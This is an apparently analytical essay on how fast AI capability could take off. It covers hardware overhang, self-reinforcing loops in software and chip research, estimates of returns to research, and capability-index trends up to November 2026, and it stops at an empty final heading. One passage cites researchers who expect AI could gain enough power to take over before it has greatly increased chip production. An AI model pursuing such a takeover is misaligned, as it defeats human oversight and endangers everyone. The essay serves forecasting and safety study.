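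If hardware is the main constraint on AI, researchers will build the first human-level system as soon as they can afford a machine big enough to run it. That system will use most of the computing power they can get, leaving little for extra copies. AI's total capacity can then grow only as fast as they obtain more hardware.

If software holds AI back, hardware keeps getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing ideas. Once they find those ideas, they can immediately run many copies of the resulting AI, or a faster or larger version. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that people who expect AI early should expect a gradual takeoff, and people who expect it late should expect a sudden one. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

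If computing power per dollar keeps growing at today's 49% a year, a ten-year delay in the software would let researchers run 54 copies for the original price of one, and a twenty-year delay about 2,900. The value of the extra copies depends on the parallel exponent, *s*. Sandberg assumed that effective intelligence is proportional to hardware, which makes 54 copies worth 54 times as much as one. On a joint task with an *s* of 0.5, they are worth about seven times as much as one.

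The argument also holds only if the missing ideas are hard to find faster. Sandberg noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically. He thought this was because discoveries depend on rare insights and on experiments that must be done in sequence, so 10,000 researchers probably can't do in one year what 1,000 can do in ten.

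He thought a late, sudden takeoff was the more dangerous kind, because most societies would be unprepared and developers would have strong reasons to cut corners on safety. Solving the software problems sooner, while hardware is still scarce, would be one way to avoid it, though he expected that to be very hard.

### Overhang when training is the expensive part

Shulman and Sandberg assumed that people write software and hardware runs it. Developers now use hardware to produce the software, by training models, and training a leading model takes far more chips than running one copy. Training the first system of a new kind can therefore take all the hardware its developer can afford, even if the system is cheap to run.

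A developer that trains a model on 100,000 GB200 chips has nearly 1,400 racks free when training ends. Under Epoch AI's idealised formulas, a rack running a model like Kimi K2.6 can serve about 130 agents with 25,000 tokens of context each before calculation becomes the limit. At that rate, the developer could run about 180,000 agents at once on its training hardware. Every new model, even one that arrives early, now comes with some overhang of this kind.

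Training takes less than half of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock at the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that five leading developers together used about 6 million at the end of 2025, including chips serving customers, and that OpenAI used about 1.7 million. A developer with a much better model could try to rent more, as Anthropic and Google have from SpaceX. But even the world's entire stock is only about twelve times what OpenAI used, and would multiply output on a joint task with an *s* of 0.5 by about 3.4.

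Most of these chips are already in use. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them from a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. An overhang can exist without idle hardware, because owners can move chips to a new model whenever it earns more than the old one. But they then lose the old model's work, so the net gain is the difference in value between the two models' work. That gain would be small if each model were only somewhat better than the last, and very large if one new model could do most jobs that its predecessor couldn't.

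Shulman and Sandberg's argument still applies to any important idea that AI lacks and that more training can't supply. If total capacity keeps growing 2.6 times a year, which depends on the supply of chips and electricity, finding that idea five years later would mean about 120 times as much hardware is available to use it. If the idea is a new way of training, the first copy could run only after months of training. If researchers find the idea in pieces, and each piece improves existing models, much of the extra hardware will already be in use by the time they find the last piece.

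## Whether AI-made gains in chips and software feed on themselves

So far, chips and training methods have improved in line with past trends. If AI systems do the research and run the factories, the rate of improvement depends on how much AI there already is. Progress could then keep speeding up without extra human effort, or speed up for a while and then slow down because each improvement takes more work than the last.

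### Three loops with very different delays

| Loop | What goes in | What comes out | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Agents' research time, compute for experiments | Training methods, data and code that get more from the same chips | Training runs, experiments, ideas that get harder to find |
| Chip design | Agents' design work, test production | Chips that do more computation per dollar | Test production, new factory equipment, replacing old chips |
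| Chip production | Chips, robots, equipment, materials, electricity | More chips of the same design | Construction, mining, power supply, permits |

The software loop is the furthest along. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic reported that AI did 26% of the company's research and development work on its own in August 2026, with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March.

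The software loop has the shortest delays. A developer can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while better hardware usually has to wait for years of manufacturing and construction. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) defines a loop's generation time as the time it takes to complete one cycle. Ord estimates this at decades for a successor to the lithography machines that print today's finest circuits, months for a better pre-training method, and seconds for a better scaffold (the program that surrounds a model and supplies its instructions and tools). But scaffolds are a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects a loop that improves only scaffolds to run out of gains quickly.

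Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described an explosive version of the chip-design loop in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and then take over designing their successors. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so the infinite series of doublings adds up to four years.

Manufacturing would break this pattern, because faster designers don't speed up chip production. If a two-year cycle consists of 18 months of design and six of manufacturing, and only the design time halves each generation, successive cycles last 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 months and never fall below six. Speed would eventually double about every six months, four times as often as before, but never become infinite.

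Ord proves more generally that if a loop can't get shorter than some minimum time, growth can't become infinite by a finite date, whatever happens within each round. He thinks it plausible that progress would accelerate while automation shortens the loop, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off near some ceiling. Even without infinite growth, the change could be dramatic and too fast for people to keep up with.

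The hardware loops are slower but may be more certain. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that loops other than software may take five to 20 years, while the software loop might take months. In their review of economic models of advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone, so that machines can build more machines, reliably raises growth a great deal. Automating research would speed up this rise in growth but might not cause it without automated production.

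### An economy in which chips make chips

Epoch AI built a toy model of the production loop. The economy's only capital is chips, AIs running on the chips make more chips, and all output goes back into the stock. Let *K* be the number of chips, *T* the training compute accumulated so far, and *q* the share of chips used for training. Since output is proportional to inference compute times *T*^*c*, as derived earlier,

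d*K*/d*t* = (1 − *q*) × *K* × *T*^*c*

d*T*/d*t* = *q* × *K*.

Epoch AI plotted the case in which *q* is ½, *c* is 1, and *K* and *T* both start at 1. This case has an exact solution. The equations become d*K*/d*t* = *KT*/2 and d*T*/d*t* = *K*/2, and dividing one by the other gives d*K*/d*T* = *T*. Therefore *K* = (*T*² + 1)/2. Substituting this into the equation for training gives d*T*/d*t* = (*T*² + 1)/4, whose solution is

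*T* = tan(*t*/4 + π/4).

The tangent becomes infinite when *t* reaches π, and so does the number of chips. The last column of the table shows what happens if new chips and training results arrive only once per unit of time.

| Time | Training compute *T* | Chips *K* | Chips if output arrives in batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 28 | 399 | 5.6 |
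| 4 | already infinite | already infinite | 15.5 |

With batches, growth is still faster than exponential, and there are about 520 chips by time 6, but the stock no longer becomes infinite in finite time, as Ord's theorem requires. A unit of time here has no fixed length. The stock initially grows at a rate of 50% per unit, so if that corresponded to 50% a year, a unit would be a year. The delay between ordering chips and using them would then also be a year, which would be optimistic for anyone who first had to build a factory.

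Epoch AI explains the acceleration by saying that each doubling of the chip stock, *K*, also doubles accumulated training, *T*. In the exact solution, when *c* is 1 and the economy is large, doubling *K* multiplies *T* by only 1.41, so the growth rate rises 41%. The number of chips still becomes infinite in finite time.

Epoch AI lists the lack of depreciation among the model's unrealistic features. Adding depreciation delays the infinity, but only a very high rate prevents it. If chips wear out at a rate of 10% per unit of time, the infinity arrives at time 3.33 instead of 3.14. At 50%, which cancels all the initial growth, it arrives at 4.44. The rate must exceed about 121% for the stock of chips to run out before better training can reverse the decline. Depreciation has a limited effect because the model lets chips wear out but assumes that improvements in training never do.

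Poor coordination between copies has a larger effect. If output is proportional to (*I* × *T*^*c*)^*s*, as in the earlier extension to joint tasks, *K* eventually grows as *T* to the power (1 + *sc*)/(2 − *s*). The economy reaches infinity in finite time only if that power is above 1, which requires the total AI exponent *a*, equal to *s*(1 + *c*), to be above 1. So growth in this economy runs away exactly when there are increasing returns to chips. With a *c* of 1 and an *s* of 0.5, the lower of Ord's estimates for swarms, growth is exponential, and with a lower *s* it slows down.

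Falling prices work the same way if the owners have to sell output to pay for materials and equipment. If the price halves whenever output quadruples, as in the earlier example, the chip economy slows to exponential growth.

Finally, the gains from training may run out. If training beyond *T* = 10 adds nothing, growth becomes exponential at about time 2.7, when there are 50 chips. By then the growth rate is ten times its starting value, so a limit on *c* can prevent growth to infinity in finite time and still leave most of the acceleration.

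### When software alone can accelerate

The software loop could run even if nobody built another chip. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if AI could do all the research on AI software while the amount of hardware stayed fixed.

Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers' worth of ideas make the software twice as efficient. After two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, two researchers finish the next one, which takes three papers, in 1.5 months, and four researchers finish the one after, which takes 4.5 papers, in just over a month. If this pattern continued forever, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. But if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2,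 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing.

Forethought measures the balance with *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software doubles when AI's total cognitive output doubles on the same hardware, whether because the AI needs less compute or because it is more capable. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. Apart from the broader measure of output, *r* is the ratio λ/(1 − φ) from Jones's formula.

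| Field | Estimated *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| AI chips, 2006 to 2022 | about 5 |
| Computing hardware over a longer period | about 7 |

Forethought gives the image-recognition estimate more weight than the others because that field is closest to current AI. It raises its estimate of *r* to between 1 and 4 because estimates based on training efficiency leave out new abilities and improvements made after training. Chan and colleagues cite newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, with central values of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

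But all these numbers come from years when researchers' compute was growing. They may have been picking the easy improvements at each new scale, and a developer with fixed hardware would have no new scales to explore. Forethought therefore lowers its estimate for fixed hardware to between 0.5 and 2, a range in which software progress could either speed up or slow down.

Software progress could be fast at first even if *r* is too low for it to keep accelerating. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as good in ten months. Forethought thinks this might be similar to the current yearly rate of progress from software and hardware together. Knowing that progress would slow down is therefore not enough to conclude that the first year would be manageable.

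New models also take time to train. If every round needs a three-month training run, the loop can't complete more than four rounds a year. Forethought answers that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the runs. With a 30-fold gain, for instance, they could train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. Shorter runs speed up the loop but make each new model a smaller advance than it could have been, and Ord doubts that training time can approach zero.

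*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how close the loop is to sustaining itself now, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In the paper's model, progress accelerates without growth in human labour or compute if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

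The actual figure seems to be lower. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8, the index rose 16 points. Anthropic staff reported that a recent model made them about four times as productive, while the benefit from Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high, because people overestimate how much AI helps them and speeding up staff doesn't speed up the rest of research equally. A METR survey of technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2% to 4% per point.

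They also suggest estimating the effect by taking the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers and multiplying it by the value of a smarter model relative to more copies. With their values for that trade-off, the loop would sustain itself only if at least half of research spending went on running AI researchers. No company publishes this share. OpenAI said that the proportion of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, which shows only that the proportion was 1% or less at the start of that period.

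The latest models may add more than the average gain since 2025 suggests. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise as AI takes over more research tasks, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

An acceleration could also be narrow. AI improves fastest at work it can check automatically, such as making code run faster, and that progress may not help with problems where success is hard to judge. If two necessary parts of training use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing, total efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which one part of the process improves rapidly until the parts that AI can't improve limit overall progress.

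A shortage of data could have the same effect. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. Models can learn from their own attempts in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but progress in biology may have to wait for experiments on living things.

### Can more researchers replace more experiments?

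A developer with a million AI researchers and a fixed number of chips may find that most of them are waiting for experiments to finish. Economists often describe this kind of limit with a formula in which one input can partly replace another:

pace of progress = (½ × *L*^ρ + ½ × *E*^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here *L* is research labour and *E* is compute for experiments, both set to 1 today, and ρ describes how well one replaces the other. Economists usually report this as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). If the elasticity is below 1, adding labour without adding compute eventually stops helping.

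| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 times | 5.7 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0 | 1 | 10 times | no limit |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 35 times | no limit |

So the conclusion depends on ρ, which nobody has measured well. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued in 2025 that ρ in this simple formula should be above −0.2, which would allow research to become at least 32 times as fast.

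The history of AI gives some support to that view. By a rough estimate, the compute available for experiments grew by a factor of about 100 million in the 13 years to 2025, while research labour grew by a factor of perhaps a few thousand. If ρ were −0.4 and the two inputs had been equally important at the start, compute would now account for less than 2% of the benefit from adding more of both, and developers wouldn't be spending billions of dollars on it.

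Compute could still be a bottleneck if an experiment is informative only when it uses at least, say, 1% as much compute as a leading training run. Training runs have grown about as fast as the compute that developers own, or faster, so the number of such experiments a developer can run has hardly changed. Measured this way, the ratio of compute to labour has changed less, and past data are much weaker evidence about whether one can replace the other.

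Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) studied how leading AI companies changed their mix of staff and compute as relative prices changed, and found that the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute depends on how compute is counted. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity was about 2.6, so labour could easily replace compute. When they counted experiments relative to the size of leading models, it was close to zero, so a software-only explosion could not happen. Cunningham and colleagues regard these findings as inconclusive, and Chan and colleagues think more data is needed to know which version is right.

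On the other side, Chan and colleagues point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. It would be an odd coincidence if cutting labour tenfold did so much harm but increasing it tenfold barely helped. This is possible, though, because companies have chosen their staff and compute to suit each other. Their researchers already say they want more compute, which suggests that labour isn't the only thing in short supply.

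Forethought suggests several ways to get more from fixed hardware. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. AI researchers could catch bugs before a run starts, stop runs as soon as the result is clear, and choose experiments more carefully. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. These methods should help, but nobody has shown by how much.

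Small experiments help less if the best improvements work only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach's group that training methods improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. They also consider an extreme example in which ability equals the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more chips.

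The same data can be read more optimistically. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to train such models, and they might have found other methods if hardware had stopped growing. A company could help settle this by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress, though Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to vary the amount of AI labour, and cheapest to ask research managers how much faster they could go with twice the staff or twice the compute.

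### Software and hardware together

In practice hardware will improve too, and better chips may be enough to keep a software feedback loop going when it is slightly too weak to sustain itself. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several kinds of research that improve one another, together with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of these loops exceeds the drag from ideas getting harder to find.

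A simplified case shows how the addition works. Suppose AI does a share *f* of research in each field, humans do the rest with constant effort, and AI's research labour grows with both better software and better chips. Then growth accelerates if

*r*(software) × *f*(software) + *r*(hardware) × *f*(hardware) > 1.

If *r* is 0.9 for software, fully automating software research isn't enough for gains to feed on themselves, because the total must exceed 1. But if *r* is 5 for hardware, also automating just 5% of hardware research adds 0.25 and brings the total to 1.15. Such a small amount of hardware automation is enough because past research on chips has been so productive.

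In the paper's own simulation, which follows trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in the other sectors lead to a mathematical singularity, meaning infinite growth in the model, within six years. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues agree that this is possible in principle, but note that we have no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

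The simplified condition also leaves out the delay between designing a better chip and using it. If a new generation takes two years to reach data centres, only three rounds of the hardware loop fit in the six years, so most of the acceleration would have to come from software or from chips that owners were already installing.

Money can speed up the hardware loop but may also slow it. AI companies have paid for most of their chips with outside investment rather than revenue, so the loop depends on investors' expectations as well as on AI revenue. Cunningham and colleagues add that local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

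### The case against runaway growth

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that believers in an intelligence explosion have not supported the growth assumption it depends on. Even if a machine can design a slightly better machine, its successor may not be able to make an equally large improvement, and the improvements may not continue for many rounds. He expects good ideas to become harder to find and thinks any one bottleneck would be enough to slow the whole process. He also thinks a claim this unusual needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have offered.

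Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity in semiconductors has therefore fallen steeply, and the industry has kept up its pace only by hiring more researchers.

But the same figures imply a high *r*. Over about 43 years, density doubled roughly every two years, or about 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or only 4.2 doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of density. Falling research productivity would stop a loop only if it fell faster than the number of researchers grew, and if chip density had multiplied the number of chip researchers, they would have grown far faster than the industry needed to sustain that pace. Bloom's result does rule out progress continuing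 at the old pace with a fixed number of researchers.

Five may well be too high for the future, and Forethought says its hardware estimates might be somewhat too generous. Much of the cost of chip research goes to equipment and test production, which extra AI designers can't replace.

In 2014, Naam drew a different argument from the chip industry. Intel already employed tens of thousands of clever people and gave them powerful computers to design better ones, but this had not led to runaway improvement. He also argued that the difficulty of making a mind may rise faster than its intelligence. For example, if a mind twice as capable takes four times as much work, *r* is 0.5, and each doubling of capability takes twice as long as the last.

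The Intel example is weaker than it looks, because Intel's computers did only part of the design work and better chips didn't give the company more engineers. It shows that a partial loop can run for decades without exploding, which the models above also predict. Naam's point about difficulty is a claim about the value of *r*. He could be right, but most estimates of *r* for AI software are above 1, and they come from AI research rather than from an analogy.

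Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* responds to arguments like Naam's. It argues that even if the hardest version of a problem becomes impossibly difficult, an AI can settle for an approximate solution, use more hardware, or choose an easier problem that serves the same purpose. A small advantage in ability can also be worth a great deal, as in a chess match or a financial market. This is a good answer to the claim that diminishing returns will keep AI weak, but it doesn't show that the loop accelerates, because an AI can become very powerful even if each improvement takes longer than the last.

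Researchers have partly met Thorstad's demand for evidence by estimating *r*, how much AI helps them, and how much work it does without them. But these estimates cover only a few years and rely on proxies, self-reports and the assumption of constant returns. They make acceleration plausible but don't support the assumption that it would continue over many orders of magnitude.

### What increasing returns to scale can and cannot change

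In the production loop, the number of chips grows faster than exponentially, rather than just exponentially, if *a* is above 1. The work also suits AI fairly well, since much of manufacturing consists of independent jobs, where *s* should be close to 1. But pouring concrete or building a power station takes just as long whatever the exponents are, and the batch version of Epoch AI's economy shows that a fixed delay can matter more than everything else in the equations.

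Increasing returns matter less for chip design. If *r* is anywhere near 5 and AI can do most of the work, chip research would advance faster than its difficulty rises, even if the AI workforce had poor returns to size. The remaining obstacles are physical tests and factory equipment, which a larger or better-trained group of designers can't remove.

Software progress can still bring increasing returns when the number of chips is fixed, because a general improvement in efficiency acts like extra chips for both training and running models. If software becomes twice as efficient at both, and the developer trains a new model, the gains multiply and the AI workforce does 2^(1 + *c*) times as much independent work. For progress to accelerate, the ratio λ/(1 − φ) then only has to exceed 1/(1 + *c*), or 0.5 if *c* is 1. Forethought's allowance for new abilities, which might double its estimate of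 *r*, covers much the same effect, so adding both would be double counting.

Worse coordination would instead lower *r*. The estimates of *r* come from human researchers, and λ, the return on adding more researchers at once, may differ for AI. Suppose λ was 0.75 for the humans behind the image-recognition estimate of 1.4. If it is 0.5 for AI agents, *r* falls to 0.93, just below the threshold, before allowing for better training. If better training doubled *r*, it would rise to almost 1.9.

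All these formulas assume that λ stays the same however large the workforce gets. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this is implausible. However many engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try changes, test them and try again. A field can use only so much research effort at once, though better tools for dividing and combining work raise that limit.

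The outcome then depends on how fast the limit rises. If it keeps pace with the AI workforce, the usual models still hold. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises just fast enough to support steady growth, automation speeds up progress, but progress doesn't keep accelerating. Trammell expects AI copies with identical weights and shared records to coordinate much better than people, which would raise the limit a long way in one step. After that, coordination has to keep improving for the limit to keep rising.

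An *r* above 1 is therefore not enough to predict an explosion. The prediction also depends on how many agents can usefully work on a problem at once, which can't be estimated from data on human research. Trammell suggests measuring this by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time. The limit would be the group size at which extra agents start to duplicate one another's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast that limit moves.

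## Whether trend forecasts already include these effects

Returns to scale and feedback loops both affect how fast AI improves, and forecasters already have several years of data on that rate. Increasing returns therefore imply a takeoff faster than the trend only if there is also a reason for the trend to steepen.

### Increasing returns make the line steeper

Suppose computing power grows by a factor of 4 each year and output grows as computing power to the power 1.3. Output then grows by a factor of 4^1.3, or about 6.1, each year. After three years there is 64 times as much computing power and 223 times as much output, and output grows by the same factor in the fourth year. Output therefore follows a straight line on a logarithmic chart. A forecaster who measured output for three years and extended the line would predict the fourth year correctly, even without knowing about scale exponents.

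An exponent above 1 is therefore a reason to correct forecasts based only on chip counts, but not to expect output to grow faster than it has been.

The exponent also magnifies slowdowns. Growth in total computing capacity recently fell from 3.3 times a year to 2.6. If *a* is 1.3, this cuts output growth from 4.7 times a year to 3.5, so a forecast that extended the old output trend would have been too high.

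The same point came up in a forum discussion of a post by Greenblatt and Mallen, two AI safety researchers who think AI could become powerful enough to take over before it has greatly increased chip production. A commenter objected that algorithms, hardware and spending have always grown together, with algorithms growing faster than hardware, so the trend already reflects any advantage of software. The reply was that the trend depends on how fast the inputs grew. Algorithms had improved by a factor of 3 to 4 a year while hardware grew by a factor of about 4 and the research workforce doubled, which is equivalent to about 1.6 times the labour after allowing for duplicated effort. If AI makes research labour grow much faster than that, the old rate of progress no longer applies.

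### Three ways the line can bend upwards

| Change | Growth of output per year |
|---|---|
| None (computing power grows 4 times, *a* = 1.3) | 6.1 times |
| Computing power starts to grow 6 times a year | 10.3 times |
| *a* rises to 1.6 | 9.2 times |

Chip growth could speed up if investors spent more or if AI helped to make chips. The exponent could rise if agents learned to coordinate better. With a training-inference trade-off of 1, raising the parallel exponent *s* from 0.65 to 0.8 raises *a* from 1.3 to 1.6, and a group of agents that passed Imas and colleagues' coordination threshold would gain more. If AI replaces human researchers, more chips also increase output by increasing the amount of research.

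A single improvement doesn't change the long-run growth rate. If a new training method doubles what every team of agents produces, output doubles once and then grows at its old rate. Output will keep rising further above the old trend only if more improvements follow.

A forecaster can also extrapolate from the wrong measure. METR's task lengths and the Epoch Capabilities Index measure what one model or agent can do, not how many copies are running or how fast, so the total work that AI does can grow faster than either suggests. It can also grow more slowly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index.

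### The case against a sudden jump

Some people expect AI to depart from its past trend by gaining many years' worth of progress at once. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) measures such a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in any technology, and AI Impacts had verified about five. It found no convincing reason to think AI would be an exception, though it regarded the question as open.

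AI Impacts considered an argument similar to the claim about increasing returns. Small differences in brain size seem to go with large differences in what people and apes can do, so AI systems might improve out of proportion to their hardware. AI Impacts replied that if extra hardware brought such large gains, developers would already be using a lot of it by the time they reached any given level of ability. Increasing returns would then cause a jump only if developers suddenly became able to exploit them.

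AI Impacts gave a similar answer to the argument that copying will cause a jump in the world's total intelligence, because developers with one human-level system can soon run a huge number of them. All software is easy to copy, and a better audio player can spread to millions of machines, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying can enlarge a jump that has already happened, but AI Impacts couldn't see how it would start one. The same reasoning applies to using the chips left over from a training run to run the new model, since they would otherwise run the previous one.

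This answer depends on the previous model being nearly as good. In a 2019 forum exchange, one participant applied the same reasoning to a hardware overhang, arguing that before any AI exploits the spare hardware, another with slightly worse algorithms will exploit it slightly less well. Another replied that this fails if the missing piece is a single insight, because only an AI built after the insight can make good use of the hardware.

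The introduction of reasoning models gives some idea of how big a single insight can be. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, scored about 4 points above the trend line for models without reasoning on Epoch AI's index. That equals about eight months of progress at the old rate, far less than ten years. A larger insight may still come, but this one didn't use up much of an overhang in one step.

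A threshold in usefulness could produce a jump even if ability improved smoothly. For example, a slightly better boat may be the first that can reach the next island. AI Impacts replied that people who can see a valuable threshold will spend heavily to reach it, so the first product to cross it will be expensive, and value for money will rise more smoothly than performance. I find this convincing for thresholds that buyers can see in advance, but less so for ones nobody has noticed.

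None of this rules out a fast takeoff. AI Impacts noted that each step in a feedback loop may be only a little faster than the last, yet growth could still become fast enough to feel like a jump. It doubted this would happen because most feedback loops never become dominant, but said that quantitative models pointing to very fast growth would change its view. Such models now exist, although their conclusions depend on inputs that nobody has measured well.

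### Models that let the trend bend

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model was an early attempt to calculate how much these effects bend the trend. It started from an older forecast in which algorithms and hardware improved at steady rates until developers could afford to train AI that can do every cognitive task as well as a human professional. Davidson instead made progress in algorithms and hardware depend on how much companies spent on research, which rose as advanced AI got closer. He also had AI take over part of that research before it could do every cognitive task.

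Davidson measured takeoff from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that the second system would need 10,000 times as much effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Closing that gap takes 5.7 years if effective compute grows fivefold each year and two years if it grows a hundredfold, and Davidson expected growth somewhere in that range. In his simulations, automating research made takeoff about 2.5 times shorter, so a forecast that left out this automation would be too long by roughly the same factor.

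The speed in the model came from AI's help with research, higher spending, and developers claiming a larger share of the world's chips. It didn't depend on increasing returns to the number of researchers, since the model assumed that doubling them multiplied useful research labour by only 1.6.

| Forecast | What it measures | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI able to do 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | 25% chance of under 1 year, 50% under 3 years, 80% under 10 years |
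| Davidson, 2023 | AI able to do 20% to 100% of AI research | 10% chance of under 1 year, 30% under 3 years, 70% under 10 years |
| Davidson, 2023 | Matching professionals at every cognitive task, to far surpassing them | Probably under 1 year |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2026 | Full automation of software research and 5% elsewhere, to infinite growth in the model | Within 6 years |
| Cotra, November 2026 | Today's AI to superintelligence, if the recent acceleration compounds | Within 1 year |

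The rows start and end at different milestones, so they don't show whether forecasts are getting shorter or longer. The 2025 AI Futures Model, which bends METR's task-length curve instead of simply extending it, uses yet another pair.

The last row comes from *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was giving her own view, and she calls the calculation naive. It is also a trend forecast, but it extrapolates the acceleration as well as the speed.

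### The capability index up to November 2026

Epoch AI found that the highest score on its index has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. For models without reasoning, the rate had been 6 points a year. Extending the older line to November 2026 gives a score of about 146, but the actual record was 174, so plain extrapolation was about 28 points too low. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the acceleration in April 2024, with the rate going from about 8 points a year to 15.

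Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a fixed date, on four measures of AI ability. It judged each curve by how well it predicted results left out of the fit. On three of the measures, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data weren't enough to determine the shape of the trend.

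The break came when developers began to train models more heavily by reinforcement learning and let them use more inference compute. In effect, developers got better at turning chips into ability, which is closer to a rise in the exponent than to faster growth in chips. The speed-up may also have been narrow, since the three measures that sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, in which models get five attempts to write working code without any tools, didn't speed up.

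In November 2026 the record score rose above the newer trend line as well. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on November 9, when the trend was at about 168, which put it about five months ahead. The score was right at the top of Epoch AI's 90% range for that date, and chance alone would produce a score that high about one time in twenty. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that AI's contribution to research could be speeding up progress, but called the score "just one data point". By November 17, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it, so a quirk of one company's model is a less likely explanation.

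The published scores also allow a rough comparison of rates before and after autumn 2025.

| Rise in best score, points per year | Autumn 2024 to autumn 2025 | Autumn 2025 to June 2026 | Autumn 2025 to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 22 | 24 |
| All developers | 13 | 18 | 22 |

These rates are sensitive to the choice of endpoints. Most scores are uncertain by 2 or 3 points either way, and Epoch AI changed its scoring method in November, which moved stronger models' scores by about 1 point on average. No model released between mid-June and mid-August beat the June record, so a comparison ending in August would have shown much less acceleration. Anthropic was also catching up, since its best model in September 2025 was about 3 points behind OpenAI's. But the rise began before the November models came out.

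### Scale, software or AI-assisted research

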